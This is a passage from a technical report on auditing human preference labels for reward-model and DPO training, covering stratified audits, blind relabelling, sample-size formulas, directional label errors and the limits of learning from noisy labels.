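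With many thousands of pairs, an AI model usually has to do the sorting, and it may fail on the content that matters most. Lyu and Rahmani had a language model classify 200 prompts by topic and type of request. It returned a usable answer for 96% of them, but all eight failures were among the 22 prompts that were both harmful and about self-harm. In those eight cases, the model refused or urged the user to seek help. An auditor who dropped unclassified pairs would lose more than a third of that group. The model also marked 43 prompts as requests for step-by-step instructions when the human raters' most common answer was that they were not.

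Before relabelling starts, the auditors should mix in some pairs with known answers to measure their own error rate. One way to make these pairs is to take a sound medical answer, multiply a dose by ten and leave the confident prose unchanged. The pairs need to be as subtle as the real cases, because easy ones detect only inattention. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes an annotator of photographs who passed eight of ten attention checks and was nearly perfect for most of the session, but became less accurate in the second half.

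Including hidden repeats and randomizing the order of items add little work to an audit. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase in research papers, one annotator kept the same label on 61 of 80 repeated items and the other on 67. Because the items came in random order, any drift in the annotators' standards affected all strata alike, so comparisons between strata are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

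### Relabelling blind

Auditors should not see the recorded label, the stratum or the annotator's name, and the two responses should appear in random order. People tend to accept a label that is already there. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes this tendency in people checking image labels, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that an AI model's suggestions influenced crowdworkers on a subjective task. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) sets out to test two possible reasons for the tendency: correcting a label may take more work than accepting it, and a few correct labels at the start may lead people to trust the rest too much. Whether experts are better at resisting it is an open question.

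Even a moderate bias toward accepting the label shown could hide a region of the dataset where most labels are wrong. If auditors accepted 30% of the wrong labels because they had been shown them, a true error rate of 60% would appear as 42%, and most of the labels would seem correct.

### Comparing error rates

Overall agreement is a poor measure of label errors in a small stratum. In the 10,000-pair example, perfect auditors would agree with 89.5% of the recorded labels, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.79 when the responses appear in random order. Most researchers would call that good, but on the persuasive pairs alone, agreement is 40% and kappa is −0.20. Changing the error rate on those pairs could move overall agreement only between 85.5%, if all of them were mislabeled, and 95.5%, if none were.

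Real datasets show the same pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a complete review of a collection of documents sorted into categories such as letters and invoices. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, as in the hypothetical example, but the rate among letters was 31.3%. Most of those errors came from confusing letters with memos, which the reviewers' own criteria often did not clearly distinguish.

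The auditor should also split the errors by direction. Suppose annotators mislabel 60% of pairs in which the harmful response is more persuasive and 3% of pairs in which the safe response is. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, the overall error rate is 31.5%, which looks like careless work on a difficult subject.

### How many pairs to check

Suppose auditors find k errors in n randomly chosen pairs, and write ê = k/n. A good approximate 95% interval for the true error rate, known as the Wilson interval, is

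(ê + z²/2n ± z√(ê(1 − ê)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If an audit finds 20 errors in 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 13% to 29%. An audit of that size can show that a stratum has a problem, but not whether its error rate is twice that of another stratum.

To compare two strata with error rates e₁ and e₂, the auditor needs roughly this many pairs in each:

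n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂)) / (e₁ − e₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm if the two rates are equal. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Telling a rate of 15% from one of 10% takes about 680 pairs per stratum. Telling 60% from 5% takes about eight by the same formula, but the formula is crude for such small samples and 30 would be wiser. Showing that a rate of 60% is above one half takes about 190 pairs. An auditor who has drawn the right strata therefore needs fairly few pairs to find regions where most labels are wrong.

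Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. It samples each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by √(e(1 − e)), where e is the stratum's error rate. In the example, it would assign about 100 of 500 audits to the persuasive pairs, compared with 50 in a simple random sample. Equal samples of 250 are better for comparing strata, but the auditor must then weight the results by stratum size to estimate the overall rate. A plain average of 5% and 60% would give 32.5% instead of 10.5%.

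*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) introduces an audit that uses results as they come in to predict which strata are still most uncertain, sends more checks there, and corrects for the uneven sampling. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, it estimated the error rate to within two percentage points after a median of 603 checks, compared with 814 for random sampling. On a dataset of names in text, it reduced the number of checks only from 293 to 281. The method helps most when strata differ a lot, which is what an auditor of safety labels worries about, but Lin and colleagues did not test it on preference pairs.

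An auditor who checks the results after every batch and stops once they look convincing will raise too many false alarms, because an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Lin and colleagues avoid this by using intervals that hold at every point of the audit simultaneously. They also tried a less demanding Bayesian version without that guarantee. Its intervals contained the true value at the stopping point in 96 of 100 simulated audits, but they contained it throughout the audit in only 71.

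### Testing whether errors depend on content

Once the audit has results for several strata, a simple test can show whether one flip rate could explain them all. Let n_s be the number of audited pairs in stratum s, ê_s the error rate found there, and ê the rate across all audited pairs. The auditor computes

X² = Σ n_s(ê_s − ê)² / (ê(1 − ê))

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of strata. With 5 errors in 100 plain pairs and 60 in 100 persuasive ones, X² is about 69, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

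Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind on photographs in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. Crowdworkers relabelled the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with reliable labels. The researchers divided each true class into five clusters of similar-looking images and counted how often each cluster received each wrong label. They then compared the results with artificial errors that had the same average rates but ignored appearance. The human errors varied far more between clusters (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). The p-value probably exaggerates the certainty, because the test treats ten altered versions of the same images as separate evidence, but the conclusion is convincing. In a companion dataset with 100 classes, the most common label for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was a wrong one. Human annotators can therefore mislabel some kinds of image more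 often than not, at least when the photographs are small and blurry.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, took a different approach, which uses a trained model instead of clusters. They tested the hypothesis that errors depend only on the true label. Let w_p be the share of examples whose true class is p, and M_pq the chance that an example of class p receives label q. If the hypothesis holds, the content gives no clue to the errors beyond the true class. Even a model that recognised every class perfectly could do no better than predict the most common recorded label for each, so its expected error rate on held-out recorded labels would be at least

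1 − Σ w_p · max_q M_pq

A much lower error rate means that the model has learned to predict annotators' mistakes from the content. If the error rate is below the limit by ε on m held-out examples, the probability of such a result under the hypothesis is at most exp(−2mε²). On Clothing1M, a dataset of a million photographs of clothes, the limit was 38.2% and the model's error rate was 16.1%. Chen and colleagues put the probability below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. This calculation treats w and M as exact, although they came from a smaller, cleaned subset, but only a very unrepresentative subset could explain a gap of 22 points.

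The test transfers poorly to preference pairs. With two responses in random order and a flip rate e below one half, the limit on a model's error rate is e. If the flip rate varies with content but stays below one half everywhere, the best possible model still predicts the correct label each time, so its error rate equals the average flip rate, which is the limit. The test can therefore detect variation only when the data contain a region where most labels are wrong, because a model can lower its error rate there by predicting the wrong label.

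Even then, the test needs a lot of data. In the 10,000-pair example, the best model disagrees with 8.5% of the recorded labels, two points below the limit of 10.5%. An auditor who knew the average flip rate exactly would need about 3,750 held-out pairs for that gap to be significant. Estimating the rate to within one point takes about 3,600 audited pairs, far more than a direct comparison of strata would need.

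Another test that can help with directional errors, described in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and Yang, 2021), checks whether two classes have different error rates. An auditor could apply it to preferences by recoding each label as "the more persuasive response is better" or "the less persuasive response is better". A difference between the two error rates would mean that errors favour one style. The test needs anchor points, which are examples whose true class probabilities are known, and it gains power with more anchors and a larger sample. It also assumes that a simple logistic model fits the data. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2023) describes that assumption as often unrealistic and offers a more flexible version.

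### Changes in the rater's state

Errors may also depend on the annotator's state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material could change which responses annotators prefer. They predict that strained annotators will increasingly favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support, mainly on prompts about distress.

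In one model, a fraction f of labels comes from raters in an altered state, which changes their chance of preferring a given response by δ. The recorded preference then shifts by fδ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the shift is three percentage points, regardless of the dataset's size.

The audit checks whether raters' preferences drift during a session, change more on sensitive topics, or shift at the same time across many raters. This requires timestamps and preferably the raters' identities. The auditor can estimate each rater's exposure from the share of their recent prompts that were sensitive. The auditor must also rule out changes in the mix of prompts, the instructions or the AI models being compared as the cause.

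Nobody has yet tested the framework on real raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present it as a hypothesis, and their planned pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of one language model. They acknowledge that the pilot could validate their measures of style but could not show that raters' states caused any difference. Testing the central claim would require private records from labelling companies or a controlled experiment.

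There is some evidence that ordinary fatigue affects labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. That fits tired people repeating an answer, but the study didn't cover preference pairs or distress. An auditor should still record when each label was made, because fatigue can look like an effect of content if difficult prompts tend to come late in a session.

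Errors also cluster when pairs are labeled under shared conditions, so an audit provides less information than its size suggests. If pairs come in groups of n from the same annotator, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group, the effective sample size is the number of pairs divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With ten pairs from each of ten annotators and ρ = 0.1, the 100 pairs provide about as much information as 53 independent pairs, and the interval should be correspondingly wider.

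### How audits fail

An audit fails most seriously when the experts share the annotators' blind spot. Suppose persuasive writing fools annotators on 60% of pairs and auditors on 40%, and every pair that fools the auditors also fools the annotators. The two groups then disagree on only 20% of pairs, so the audit reports a 20% error rate when 60% of the labels are wrong. Adding more experts with the same training will not help. Seeded pairs can reveal the problem, and so can checks that do not depend on anyone's impression, such as looking up a dose or running code.

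Strata can also miss subtle cases. If the sorting model recognises only half of the 1,000 persuasive pairs, the other 500 end up among the plain ones. That group's error rate rises from 5% to 7.9%, which few people would find alarming, although the group now contains 300 wrong labels on persuasive harms. Strata that are too broad also hide the problem. A stratum of 1,000 persuasive and 1,000 plain pairs has an error rate of 32.5%, which doesn't reveal that most of the persuasive pairs are mislabelled. Auditors should read the errors they find in the apparently clean strata and look for a common feature. They need a fresh sample to test any feature they find, because the errors that suggested it will naturally seem to confirm it.

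Dividing the data finely increases the risk of false alarms. With 19 categories of harm and two directions of error, an auditor makes 38 comparisons. At a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 86% if the tests are independent and all the true rates are equal. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the significance level for each to about 0.13%. Telling a 15% error rate from a 10% one then takes about 1,430 pairs per stratum instead of 680. Checking around 50 pairs in every stratum, then drawing new, larger samples from the few that look worst, requires fewer checks. The correction then has to cover only the comparisons made on the new samples.

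## What can and cannot be learned from wrong labels

Suppose an audit finds that annotators mislabel 40% of one kind of pair and 60% of another. Given enough data, a flexible model can learn the correct preference for the first kind, but it will learn the opposite of the correct preference for the second, and more data will only make that mistake more certain. No training objective can correct this without some knowledge beyond the labels.

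### When most of the labels are right

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) examines whether a learner trained only on corrupted labels can reach the same decisions as one trained on correct labels. The analysis covers any task with two possible labels, so it applies to preference pairs.

The argument starts from the earlier formula for directional errors, in which a and b are the flip rates when y₁ and y₂, respectively, are the correct choice. With p and q for the clean and noisy preference probabilities, it reads

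q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b)

Someone who knew both flip rates could therefore calculate p from q, provided that a + b is less than one. If a + b equals one, q equals b whatever p is, and the recorded labels carry no information about the correct ones. Menon and colleagues assume that a + b is less than one for every pair.

Next, they suppose that the two flip rates are equal. Annotators may still err far more on some pairs than on others, but on any given pair they are as likely to err in one direction as in the other. Writing e for the shared rate, the condition becomes e < ½, and the formula reduces to the earlier one for a single flip rate:

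q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Since 1 − 2e is positive, q and p always lie on the same side of one half. The recorded labels therefore favour the same response as the correct labels, but less strongly. The best classifier picks the more probable label for every pair, so it stays the same even if the flip rate is 2% on open threats and 45% on drug doses.

With the usual training losses, a reward model or a DPO-trained model settles where σ(g) = q, so its score gap g has the correct sign whenever q is on the correct side of one half. Menon and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a wide range of standard losses. With a symmetric loss, even the scores that minimise the average loss are the same for clean and noisy labels.

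### The price of a high flip rate

Real models never reach the best classifier exactly, so it matters how much a small shortfall costs. The usual measure is regret, which is how much more often a model disagrees with fresh labels than the best possible rule would. If correct labels favour a response 90% of the time, choosing the other one raises disagreement from 10% to 90%, a cost of 80 percentage points. In general the cost of ordering a pair wrongly is |2p − 1| when measured on correct labels and |2q − 1| when measured on recorded ones. By the formula above, the recorded cost is 1 − 2e times the true one. Averaging over all pairs gives

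clean regret ≤ noisy regret / (1 − 2 × maximum flip rate)

A model that falls one point short of the best possible agreement with the recorded labels could fall about 1.1 points short on correct labels if the maximum flip rate is 5%, 10 points short if it is 45%, and 50 points short if it is 49%.

The bound describes the worst case, in which all the model's mistakes fall on the pairs with the highest flip rate. This case is somewhat realistic, because mistakes will tend to collect on those pairs, where the labels give the weakest guidance.

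More data can make up for a weak signal, but a lot of it is needed. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure the signal at each point by comparing the two margins:

relative signal strength = (q − ½) / (p − ½), or zero if q and p lie on opposite sides of one half

When both flip rates equal e, the signal strength is 1 − 2e. The part of the regret due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/(κ√n), where n is the number of labels and κ is a signal strength that nearly all the data exceed. Halving the signal therefore quadruples the number of labels needed. At a flip rate of 45%, the signal is a tenth of its full strength, so by this scaling 1,000 labels give about as much assurance as ten correct ones.

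### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee concerns the best rules among all possible rules, so a model that cannot represent the best rule may go wrong even if every flip rate is below one half. Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length. In 600 pairs the longer response is safer, and annotators mislabel 40% of them. In another 400 the shorter one is safer, and annotators mislabel 5%. Trained on correct labels, the model would prefer longer responses and order 600 pairs correctly. But only 380 of the 1,000 recorded labels favour the longer response (360 from the larger group and 20 from the smaller), so the model learns to prefer shorter ones and gets those 600 pairs wrong.

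Menon and colleagues explain the effect for a simple loss and a linear model. Each example influences the model in proportion to 1 − 2e, so noisy examples have less influence than clean ones. They also cite Long and Servedio (2008), who showed that even uniform noise can make some linear classifiers no better than guessing. This limit probably matters less for a language model than for a small classifier, because a language model is much more flexible. But the example of 10,000 pairs showed that flexibility is not always an advantage.

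The guarantee also covers only the question of which response is preferred more than half the time. A developer may want a stricter threshold, for example to select pairs on which correct labels favour one response at least 90% of the time. For a threshold t, Menon and colleagues show that the matching cutoff in the recorded labels is

t + e(1 − 2t)

When t is 90%, the cutoff is 86% where the flip rate is 5% and 58% where it is 40%. Applying the 86% cutoff everywhere would throw out clear cases on the subjects that annotators find hard. The cutoff is the same for every flip rate only when t is 50%.

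For the same reason, a model can rank a pair correctly and still learn much too weak a preference. If annotators mislabel 5% of pairs where the harm is clear (p = 1), the recorded odds in favour of the safe response are 19 to 1, but at 40% they are only 1.5 to 1. With β = 1, fully trained DPO would multiply the model's odds of giving the safe response rather than the harmful one by these same factors. The model can therefore remain dangerous on content that is often mislabelled, even if it ranks the safe response higher in every test.

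Where most labels are wrong, 1 − 2e is negative and the guarantee reverses. Menon and colleagues assume this doesn't happen. Zhu and colleagues allow it and bound the resulting loss. If the clean and noisy majority labels differ on a share ε of the data, ordinary training on a suitable class of models loses at most ε, plus an amount that shrinks with more data. No method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee a loss below ε/2. In the 10,000-pair example, ε is 10%, and ordinary training misorders all 1,000 persuasive pairs. Someone who knew that the labels on such pairs were unreliable, but not which way they erred, could toss a coin for each pair and get about half of them right.

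The share of the data in such regions matters more than the overall error rate. Zhu and colleagues examined the noisiest set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs, in which 40.2% of labels are wrong. They estimate that at most 4% of the data lies in regions where the correct class is no longer the most likely label. A simple linear classifier trained on these labels, without correcting them, still classified 95.7% of the test images correctly. Its accuracy also depended on image features from a large network that had learned them without labels.

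Preference data tolerate fewer label errors than data with many classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so if wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine, the correct class can in principle remain the most common label at an error rate of almost 90%. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so the correct answer remains the more common label only if the error rate is below 50%.

### Errors on close calls

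Ranking pairs by how strongly the labels favour one response is harder than picking the favoured response in each pair. Suppose one pair contains a persuasive but unmistakable harm, with p = 1 and a flip rate of 40%, and another contains a milder, plainly worded harm, with p = 0.8 and a flip rate of 5%. The recorded labels favour the safe response 60% of the time in the first pair and 77% in the second, so ranking by recorded labels wrongly puts the second pair ahead of the first.

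Menon and colleagues identify a kind of error that preserves the ranking, which they call boundary-consistent noise. It must meet three conditions. First, the flip rates depend on a pair only through a score that ranks pairs in the same order as p does. Second, neither flip rate increases as p moves away from ½ in either direction. Third, the difference a − b does not increase as p rises, which is always true when the two rates are equal. Under these conditions, a pair with a higher p always has a higher q.

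A regret bound like the earlier one then holds for ranking. The factor is again 1/(1 − 2 × maximum flip rate), but the maximum is now of the average of a and b. The bound also includes a correction for how common each label is, which disappears when the two responses appear in random order.

The condition on a − b matters for directional errors. Suppose half the labels flip when p is at most one half and y₂ is the correct choice, and no other labels flip. A pair with p = 0.4 then has q = 0.7, while a pair with p = 0.6 keeps q = 0.6, so their order is reversed.

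To test the theory, Menon and colleagues took images of handwritten sixes and sevens and flipped labels most often near the boundary between the two digits. With 30% of the labels flipped, a standard least-squares classifier classified 94.5% of clean test images correctly. With 39.5% flipped, its accuracy fell to 82.6%, while the Isotron, an algorithm that learns how scores relate to labels instead of assuming the relation in advance, reached 87.7%. Because the researchers designed the errors to satisfy the theory's conditions, the experiment cannot show how closely human errors follow them.

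Near-ties in preference data probably come close to meeting this condition. Annotators will often disagree with a policy expert when two answers are almost equally safe, but rarely when one is an open threat. Persuasive harms are an exception. Experts may have no doubt about them, which puts p near 1, but the flip rate is still very high.

If annotators err mostly on close calls, and equally in both directions, the main effect is to shrink a reward model's scores. Suppose that correct labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap g, but annotators are only half as sensitive to the gap, so they choose the better response with probability σ(g/2) instead of σ(g). This is equivalent to flipping about 25% of correct labels when the gap is 0.4, 10% when it is 4, and 2% when it is 8. A model trained on these labels learns exactly half of every gap but still ranks every pair correctly. In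 DPO, this has the same effect as doubling β, so a developer could undo it by halving β.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) analyses a model in which each response's score has a mean and a spread. Doubling every mean and spread leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so preference data alone cannot distinguish strong preferences that annotators perceive poorly from weak preferences that they perceive well.

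Training can tolerate many of these errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the researchers drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend they had found without noise persisted, with a slightly looser fit. They suspect that more samples would average out the noise and make the trend clearer.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a study of reward models trained on graded preferences, also suggests that errors in the strength of a preference do little harm. Models trained on systematically shifted labels averaged between 80.8% and 84.6% accuracy on the test suite RewardBench, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. This is probably because most shifts changed how strongly a label favoured a response, not which response it favoured.

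Errors on close calls stop being harmless when they favour one side. If annotators wrongly choose the more polished response in 10% of the cases where the plainer one is correct, and never err the other way, the recorded majority is wrong whenever correct labels would favour the plainer response by less than about 56 to 44.

### Errors that favour one side

Directional errors break the guarantee of Menon and colleagues because the guarantee needs equal flip rates. Take the earlier case of a flat warning against a warm, persuasive message, and suppose annotators choose wrongly 60% of the time when the warning is correct and 5% of the time when the persuasive message is. The two rates add up to 65%, well below one. The probability that a label favours the warning is

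q = 0.4p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.35p

Even if all experts prefer the warning (p = 1), only 40% of the labels favour it. Most recorded labels therefore favour the persuasive message on every pair of this kind, whichever message experts prefer.

The labels still contain information, since q rises from 5% to 40% as p rises from 0 to 1. But the correct cutoff for deciding which response is better is now 22.5%, the value of q for an evenly balanced pair (p = ½). Someone who knew the flip rates could use this cutoff. An ordinary reward model in effect uses a cutoff of 50%, which q never reaches, so it misjudges every pair in which the warning is the better answer.

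The majority can be reversed even when both flip rates are below one half. With rates of 40% and 5%, a pair on which correct labels favour the warning 80% of the time has q = 49%, so the recorded majority is wrong. Zhu and colleagues give the exact conditions under which the correct majority is sure to survive. If the correct label is certain for every pair, both flip rates must be below one half. If correct labels can be divided in any proportion, the two rates must also be equal. A written policy that settles most disputes makes an audit easier and, by moving p towards 0 or 1, makes the correct majority harder to reverse.

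The right cutoff can be learned from the data in one special case. Suppose the flip rates of 60% and 5% apply to all the pairs, and the warning is the correct choice in exactly half of them. Then 22.5% of the labels favour the warning, which is the same as the cutoff. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, use this fact to build a training method that does not need the flip rates. They also prove that this is the only such case. With more than two classes, or two that are not equally common, noisy labels do not determine the best classifier, even if the flip rates are the same for all content and the learner knows how common each class is.

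The method quickly fails when the classes are unbalanced. If the warning is correct in 80% of the pairs, the labels favour it 33% of the time. A 33% cutoff would misjudge a pair with p = 0.7, for which q is 29.5%. Bakshi and Maity point out that noisy labels alone cannot show whether the classes are balanced. Randomizing the order of the responses balances their positions but does not help, because these errors depend on persuasiveness.

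Learning is harder when the flip rates can also vary with the content. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, let both rates vary freely, as long as their sum never exceeds some number ρ below one. They prove that every learning method has an expected regret of at least ρ/16 in some situation, however many noisy labels it is trained on.

Their proof describes two possible worlds that produce identical labels. Applied to preference pairs with ρ = 0.5, it works as follows. A quarter of the data consists of pairs with certain answers, some favouring y₁ and some favouring y₂. On the other three quarters, the two worlds differ:

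| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels favouring y₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Flip rate when y₁ is correct | 1/4 | 0 |
| Flip rate when y₂ is correct | 0 | 1/4 |
| Recorded labels favouring y₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

On these pairs, a learner should choose y₁ in world A and y₂ in world B. But the labels are evenly split in both worlds, and a million more would not change that. A learner that chooses wrongly loses 33 percentage points on three quarters of the data, or 25 points overall. The pairs with certain answers do not help, because their flip rates give no information about the rates elsewhere.

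Im and Grigas conclude that learning reliably when label errors depend on the content being judged takes clean samples or strong assumptions. They also show that the regret of ordinary training is at most 3ρ plus a term that shrinks with more data. Since the unavoidable loss and the loss from ordinary training both grow in proportion to ρ, they argue that without further assumptions, more sophisticated methods such as loss correction are unnecessary.

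The two bounds differ by a factor of 48, so one method could still do much better than another. With ρ = 0.5, the lower bound is about 3 percentage points and the upper bound is 150, which sets no limit because it is above 100. Both bounds describe the worst case, and a correction method may well help on a real dataset where its assumptions hold, although those assumptions cannot be confirmed from the labels.

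This result does not contradict the guarantee of Menon and colleagues. If the two flip rates are equal and add up to less than one, each must be below one half, so the recorded majority is right. If the rates can differ, one can exceed one half while their sum stays below one, as with 60% in one direction and 5% in the other.

### Three explanations for the same labels

The two worlds are an example of non-identifiability, which means that different explanations fit the data equally well. Preference labels have this problem even without directional errors. Suppose that, across many similar pairs, 40% of labels favour a flat warning over a warm message. With a single flip rate e, at least three quite different explanations fit:

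| Correct labels favouring the warning (p) | Flip rate (e) | Recorded labels favouring the warning | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 40% | The warm message is harmful and fools most annotators |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | It is a close call, and nobody makes a mistake |
| 0% | 40% | 40% | The warm message is clearly better, but annotators often miss this |

A developer should reverse the preference in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second and strengthen it in the third. A model that predicts the 40% exactly fits all three cases, so neither a bigger model nor a lower loss on held-out labels helps the developer tell which case applies.

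Assuming that e is below one half rules out the first explanation and settles which response is better, but p could still be anything from 0 to 40%. Without that assumption, p could also be anything from 60% to 100%. If the two directions have different flip rates, every value of p is possible, including an exact tie in which the flip rate is 20 points higher when the warning is correct. The conclusion about which response is better therefore depends on the assumption that most labels are right, which fails in a majority-wrong region.

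Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, give a similar example with three classes, where the recorded labels are split 25%, 45% and 30%. One set of error rates implies that the second class is correct 59% of the time, and another implies 70%. Their example is milder than the one above because the second class is the most likely in both cases. With preferences, different error rates that explain the same recorded labels can imply different preferred responses.

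Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which makes the problem worse. Even the 40% figure is then an estimate that depends on treating different pairs as similar enough to pool. Extra data can narrow the possibilities under suitable assumptions. Nguyen and colleagues propose three or more labels for each pair, while *CleanRM* (2026) uses a few clean labels.

### Errors that generalise and errors that do not

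During training, a model can fit randomly flipped labels only by memorising individual pairs, which is of little use on new pairs. But if annotators tend to prefer harmful responses that are persuasive, the errors follow a rule that the model can learn and apply to new pairs.

*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that large networks can memorise their training data, reaching near-perfect accuracy on it even when a substantial share of the labels is random. Memorising wrong labels can hurt performance on new data. When Zhu and colleagues trained an entire image network on noisy labels, its accuracy fell as the noise increased. A linear classifier on fixed features has much less capacity to memorise, and its accuracy held steady. But limiting a model's capacity to memorise will not stop it from learning a simple rule. If the fixed features distinguish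 persuasive text from plain text, even a linear classifier can learn to prefer harmful text that is persuasive.

Entirely random labels contain no pattern for a reward model to learn. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a model trained on such labels scored 53.2% on RewardBench, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model trained with half its labels random scored 75.7%, so it still learned a good deal from the other half.

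Collecting more labels helps only where annotators are right more than half the time. Suppose they mislabel 60% of persuasive harms. The chance that most labels in a sample are right is 17% for ten pairs, about 6% for 50, and less than one in a billion for 1,000. If they mislabel 40% instead, a correct majority becomes almost certain as the sample grows. A developer who responds to poor results by buying more labels from the same annotators will therefore fix the regions where most labels are right and entrench the errors in the others.

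*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) shows that wrong labels dominate the reward model's training updates where the probability of an error is high. When errors are random and rare, correct labels on similar pairs outweigh the wrong ones, so the model has to memorise each wrong label to fit it. Where most labels on similar pairs are wrong, the model has to memorise the correct ones instead.

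Networks tend to fit correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later, so a common defence is to stop training early or treat pairs that the model learns slowly as suspect. Wei and colleagues found that this works less well for human errors. On CIFAR-10, networks memorised human mistakes more readily than artificial ones at the same error rate. The researchers attribute this to people erring on misleading or ambiguous images, so that their mistakes follow patterns in the pictures.

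*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem with preference labels used to train agents on control tasks. The researchers made simulated annotators' errors depend on features of the behaviour being compared, then applied a leading method for filtering out bad labels. These errors were much harder to find than uniform ones, and the agents performed poorly.

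## Estimating the error rate for each kind of pair

Recorded labels alone do not determine the flip rate, so estimating it requires extra information. This can come from pairs whose correct label is certain, several labels for the same pair, labels on similar pairs, annotators' track records, or a small set of trusted labels. Most methods that use these sources can misclassify a region where most labels are wrong as one where most are right.

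### The transition matrix of a preference pair

A transition matrix gives the probability that each correct label ends up as each possible recorded label. For a preference pair, the two flip rates a and b fill it completely:

| | Recorded: y₁ better | Recorded: y₂ better |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: y₁ better | 1 − a | a |
| Correct: y₂ better | b | 1 − b |

In principle every pair has its own matrix. Most estimation methods assume that one matrix holds for the whole dataset, so that errors depend on the correct label but not on the text. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still makes this assumption. It also assumes that annotators give a label more often when it is correct than when it is not. With two classes, this means that the two flip rates must sum to less than 1 (a + b < 1), so one can be 60% only if the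 other is below 40%.

The class "y₁ is better" in a preference pair describes only the position of the better response, whereas the class "cat" in a photo dataset describes the picture itself. If position does not influence the annotators, swapping the two responses also swaps the flip rates a and b. When responses appear in random order, a matrix based on position therefore has equal flip rates in both rows, however lopsided the real errors are. For example, if the flip rate is 60% when the flat warning is correct and 5% when the warm, persuasive message is correct, and each is correct in half the pairs, the position matrix shows 32.5% in both directions. The classes have to describe content to reveal the direction of the errors, for example by recording whether the more persuasive response won. Adding a swapped copy of every pair with its label reversed makes the position matrix perfectly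 symmetric but adds no information about the errors.

### Pairs whose answer is certain

*Dual T* (2020) describes the usual way to estimate flip rates, which relies on anchor points, or examples whose correct label is certain. A developer trains a model to predict the recorded labels, finds an anchor point for each class, and reads the flip rates from the model's predictions at those points. This works because the noisy preference probability q equals 1 − a when p is 1 and b when p is 0. If 95% of labels favour a polite refusal over an open threat, the flip rate for such pairs is 5%.

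The problem arises when the developer applies that 5% to all the other pairs. In the 10,000-pair example, the recorded labels favour the safe response in 40% of persuasive pairs. Correcting for a flip rate of 5% gives p = (0.40 − 0.05)/0.90, or 39%. The developer would conclude that correct labels favour the harmful response 61% of the time, so the correction slightly strengthens the wrong preference.

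Looking for anchor points among the persuasive pairs works better, but only if they are chosen without using the labels. A common shortcut is to take the examples on which the model is most confident. Where 60% of labels are wrong, the model is most confident that the harmful response is better, and treating that judgment as certain gives an estimated flip rate of 40% instead of 60%. The anchor points have to come from another source, such as a written policy or the altered medical answers that auditors can plant. If annotators label planted pairs during their ordinary work, the share they get wrong directly estimates the flip rate, as long as the planted pairs are as persuasive as the real ones.

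Estimation without anchor points requires other assumptions. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that this is because many combinations of a transition matrix and clean probabilities fit the recorded labels equally well. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) assumes a single matrix in which correct labels dominate, which rules out any region where most labels are wrong.

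### Several labels for the same pair

Suppose three annotators independently compare each warning with its persuasive message. Let π be the share of pairs in which the warning is correct, and let a and b be the flip rates when the warning and the message, respectively, are correct. Write m₁ for the chance that one annotator favours the warning, m₂ for the chance that two both do, and m₃ for the chance that all three do:

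m₁ = π(1 − a) + (1 − π)b

m₂ = π(1 − a)² + (1 − π)b²

m₃ = π(1 − a)³ + (1 − π)b³

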